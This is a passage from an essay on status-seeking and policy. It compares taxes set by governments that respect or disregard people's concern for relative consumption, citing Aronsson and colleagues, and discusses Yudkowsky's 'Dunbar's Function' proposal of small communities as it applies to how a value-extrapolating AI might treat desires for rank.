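Whether a government respects status concerns may make little difference to the right tax. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares a government that respects all its citizens' preferences with one that disregards their concern for how much they consume relative to others. The two often arrive at very similar rules for taxing an extra unit of income, and sometimes at identical ones. In simulations, their tax levels and the amount they redistribute are often similar too.

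For example, suppose a third of the value anyone gets from an extra dollar comes from getting further ahead of the average. When Alice earns another dollar, she raises the average slightly, and the small losses to everyone else add up to a third of a dollar. A government that respects status concerns taxes her a third of the dollar to make her bear those losses. A government that disregards status concerns does not count those losses, but it thinks Alice works too hard because a third of the dollar's value to her should not matter, so it also taxes her a third.

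According to the 2017 version of Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's paper, the rules are identical if people compare themselves with the average, all care equally about the comparison, and the government faces none of the usual obstacles to redistributing income. If some people care more than others, the simple case gives different taxes. Suppose half the population is like Alice, and the other half is like Carol, who does not care about status.

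| | Everyone is like Alice | Half are like Alice and half like Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Government that respects status concerns | 33% for everyone | 17% for everyone |
| Government that disregards them | 33% for everyone | 33% for people like Alice, nothing for people like Carol |

The first government taxes Carol because her earnings make people like Alice feel poorer, while the second taxes only people whose motives it disapproves of. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman noted in 2014 that even when everyone cares equally, some differences remain once the government faces the ordinary obstacles to redistribution.

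Designers who disagreed about whether an AI should exclude desires for rank might therefore still agree to limit many costly contests. They would find it harder to agree on who should pay, because people differ in how much they care about rank. The tax also wouldn't settle who should come first.

The two governments can differ much more when people compare themselves with foreigners. Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2020), in *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy*, show that a national government that respects status concerns will count its own citizens' pleasure in outdoing foreigners but ignore what the foreigners lose. If every country does this, the result is generally not the best for the world. Governments that disregard status can reach what they regard as the best result for the world without coordinating, because each only has to correct its own citizens' behaviour.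 The two kinds of government may even disagree about whether people are saving too much or too little. CEV would count the foreigners' loss because it covers everyone alive, but an AI that extrapolated only one country would ignore it, as a national government that respects status does.

### Smaller communities

In his essay *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky suggests changing whom people compare themselves with. He says he might agree that judging our happiness by other people's success is one of the least pleasant parts of human nature. But he thinks people should be slow to make deep changes to their minds, so he first considers changing their surroundings.

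"Dunbar's Function" is named after Robin Dunbar, who compared brain size with group size in primates and calculated a natural group size of about 150 for humans. Yudkowsky calls a literal reading of that number "more or less bogus" and says a close-knit band of hunter-gatherers would typically have 30 to 50 members. People now compare themselves with billions. They are unlikely to meet Bill Gates or Angelina Jolie, but they hear about the very rich and the very beautiful so often that such people seem to make up a large part of the world. Yudkowsky calls this "the illusion of increased competition". In a small band, a larger share of people could be the best at something that mattered.

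If eight billion people lived in communities of 50, there would be 160 million communities, each with its own fastest runner. A community that valued 50 different skills could have a different member who was best at each. Yudkowsky wants these to be skills that people would take up anyway. The board game Go would count, but "playing tennis using a football" seems rather artificial to him. He thinks the modern world has far more than 50 natural specialities but far fewer than six billion, roughly the world's population when he wrote. He thinks everyone could eventually belong to a single community if people became clever enough to follow many more specialities and relationships.

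Small communities would remove two of the conditions that McAdams gives for a built-in conflict, since fewer people would compare themselves with one another or use the same scale. Carol could be the tallest person in her village whatever happened to Alice in hers. This would not help anyone who wanted to be the tallest person in the world, and a small group can also make rivalry worse. One commenter on the essay, who had experience of universities, agreed that academics specialise until their field is small enough for them to stand out, but said that the most successful academics they knew were extraordinarily competitive and treated other high achievers in academia as if they were the whole world.

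Another commenter argued that migration counts against the idea that wealthy neighbours make people unhappy, since so many people move to richer places. A third replied that some immigrants to Canada had been despondent for a while after they arrived because their social position had fallen sharply, even though their incomes had risen. They may not have expected this when they moved, or may have thought the better opportunities were worth it.

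An AI that sorted people into villages would be managing their lives in the way Yudkowsky warns against. It could instead make it easier for people to leave their communities. He points out that hunter-gatherers who disliked their band could leave with friends and forage elsewhere, whereas people today depend on expensive equipment and many contacts and contracts. If the AI made it easy to start a new community, people tired of competing with the whole world could leave, while those who enjoyed it could stay.
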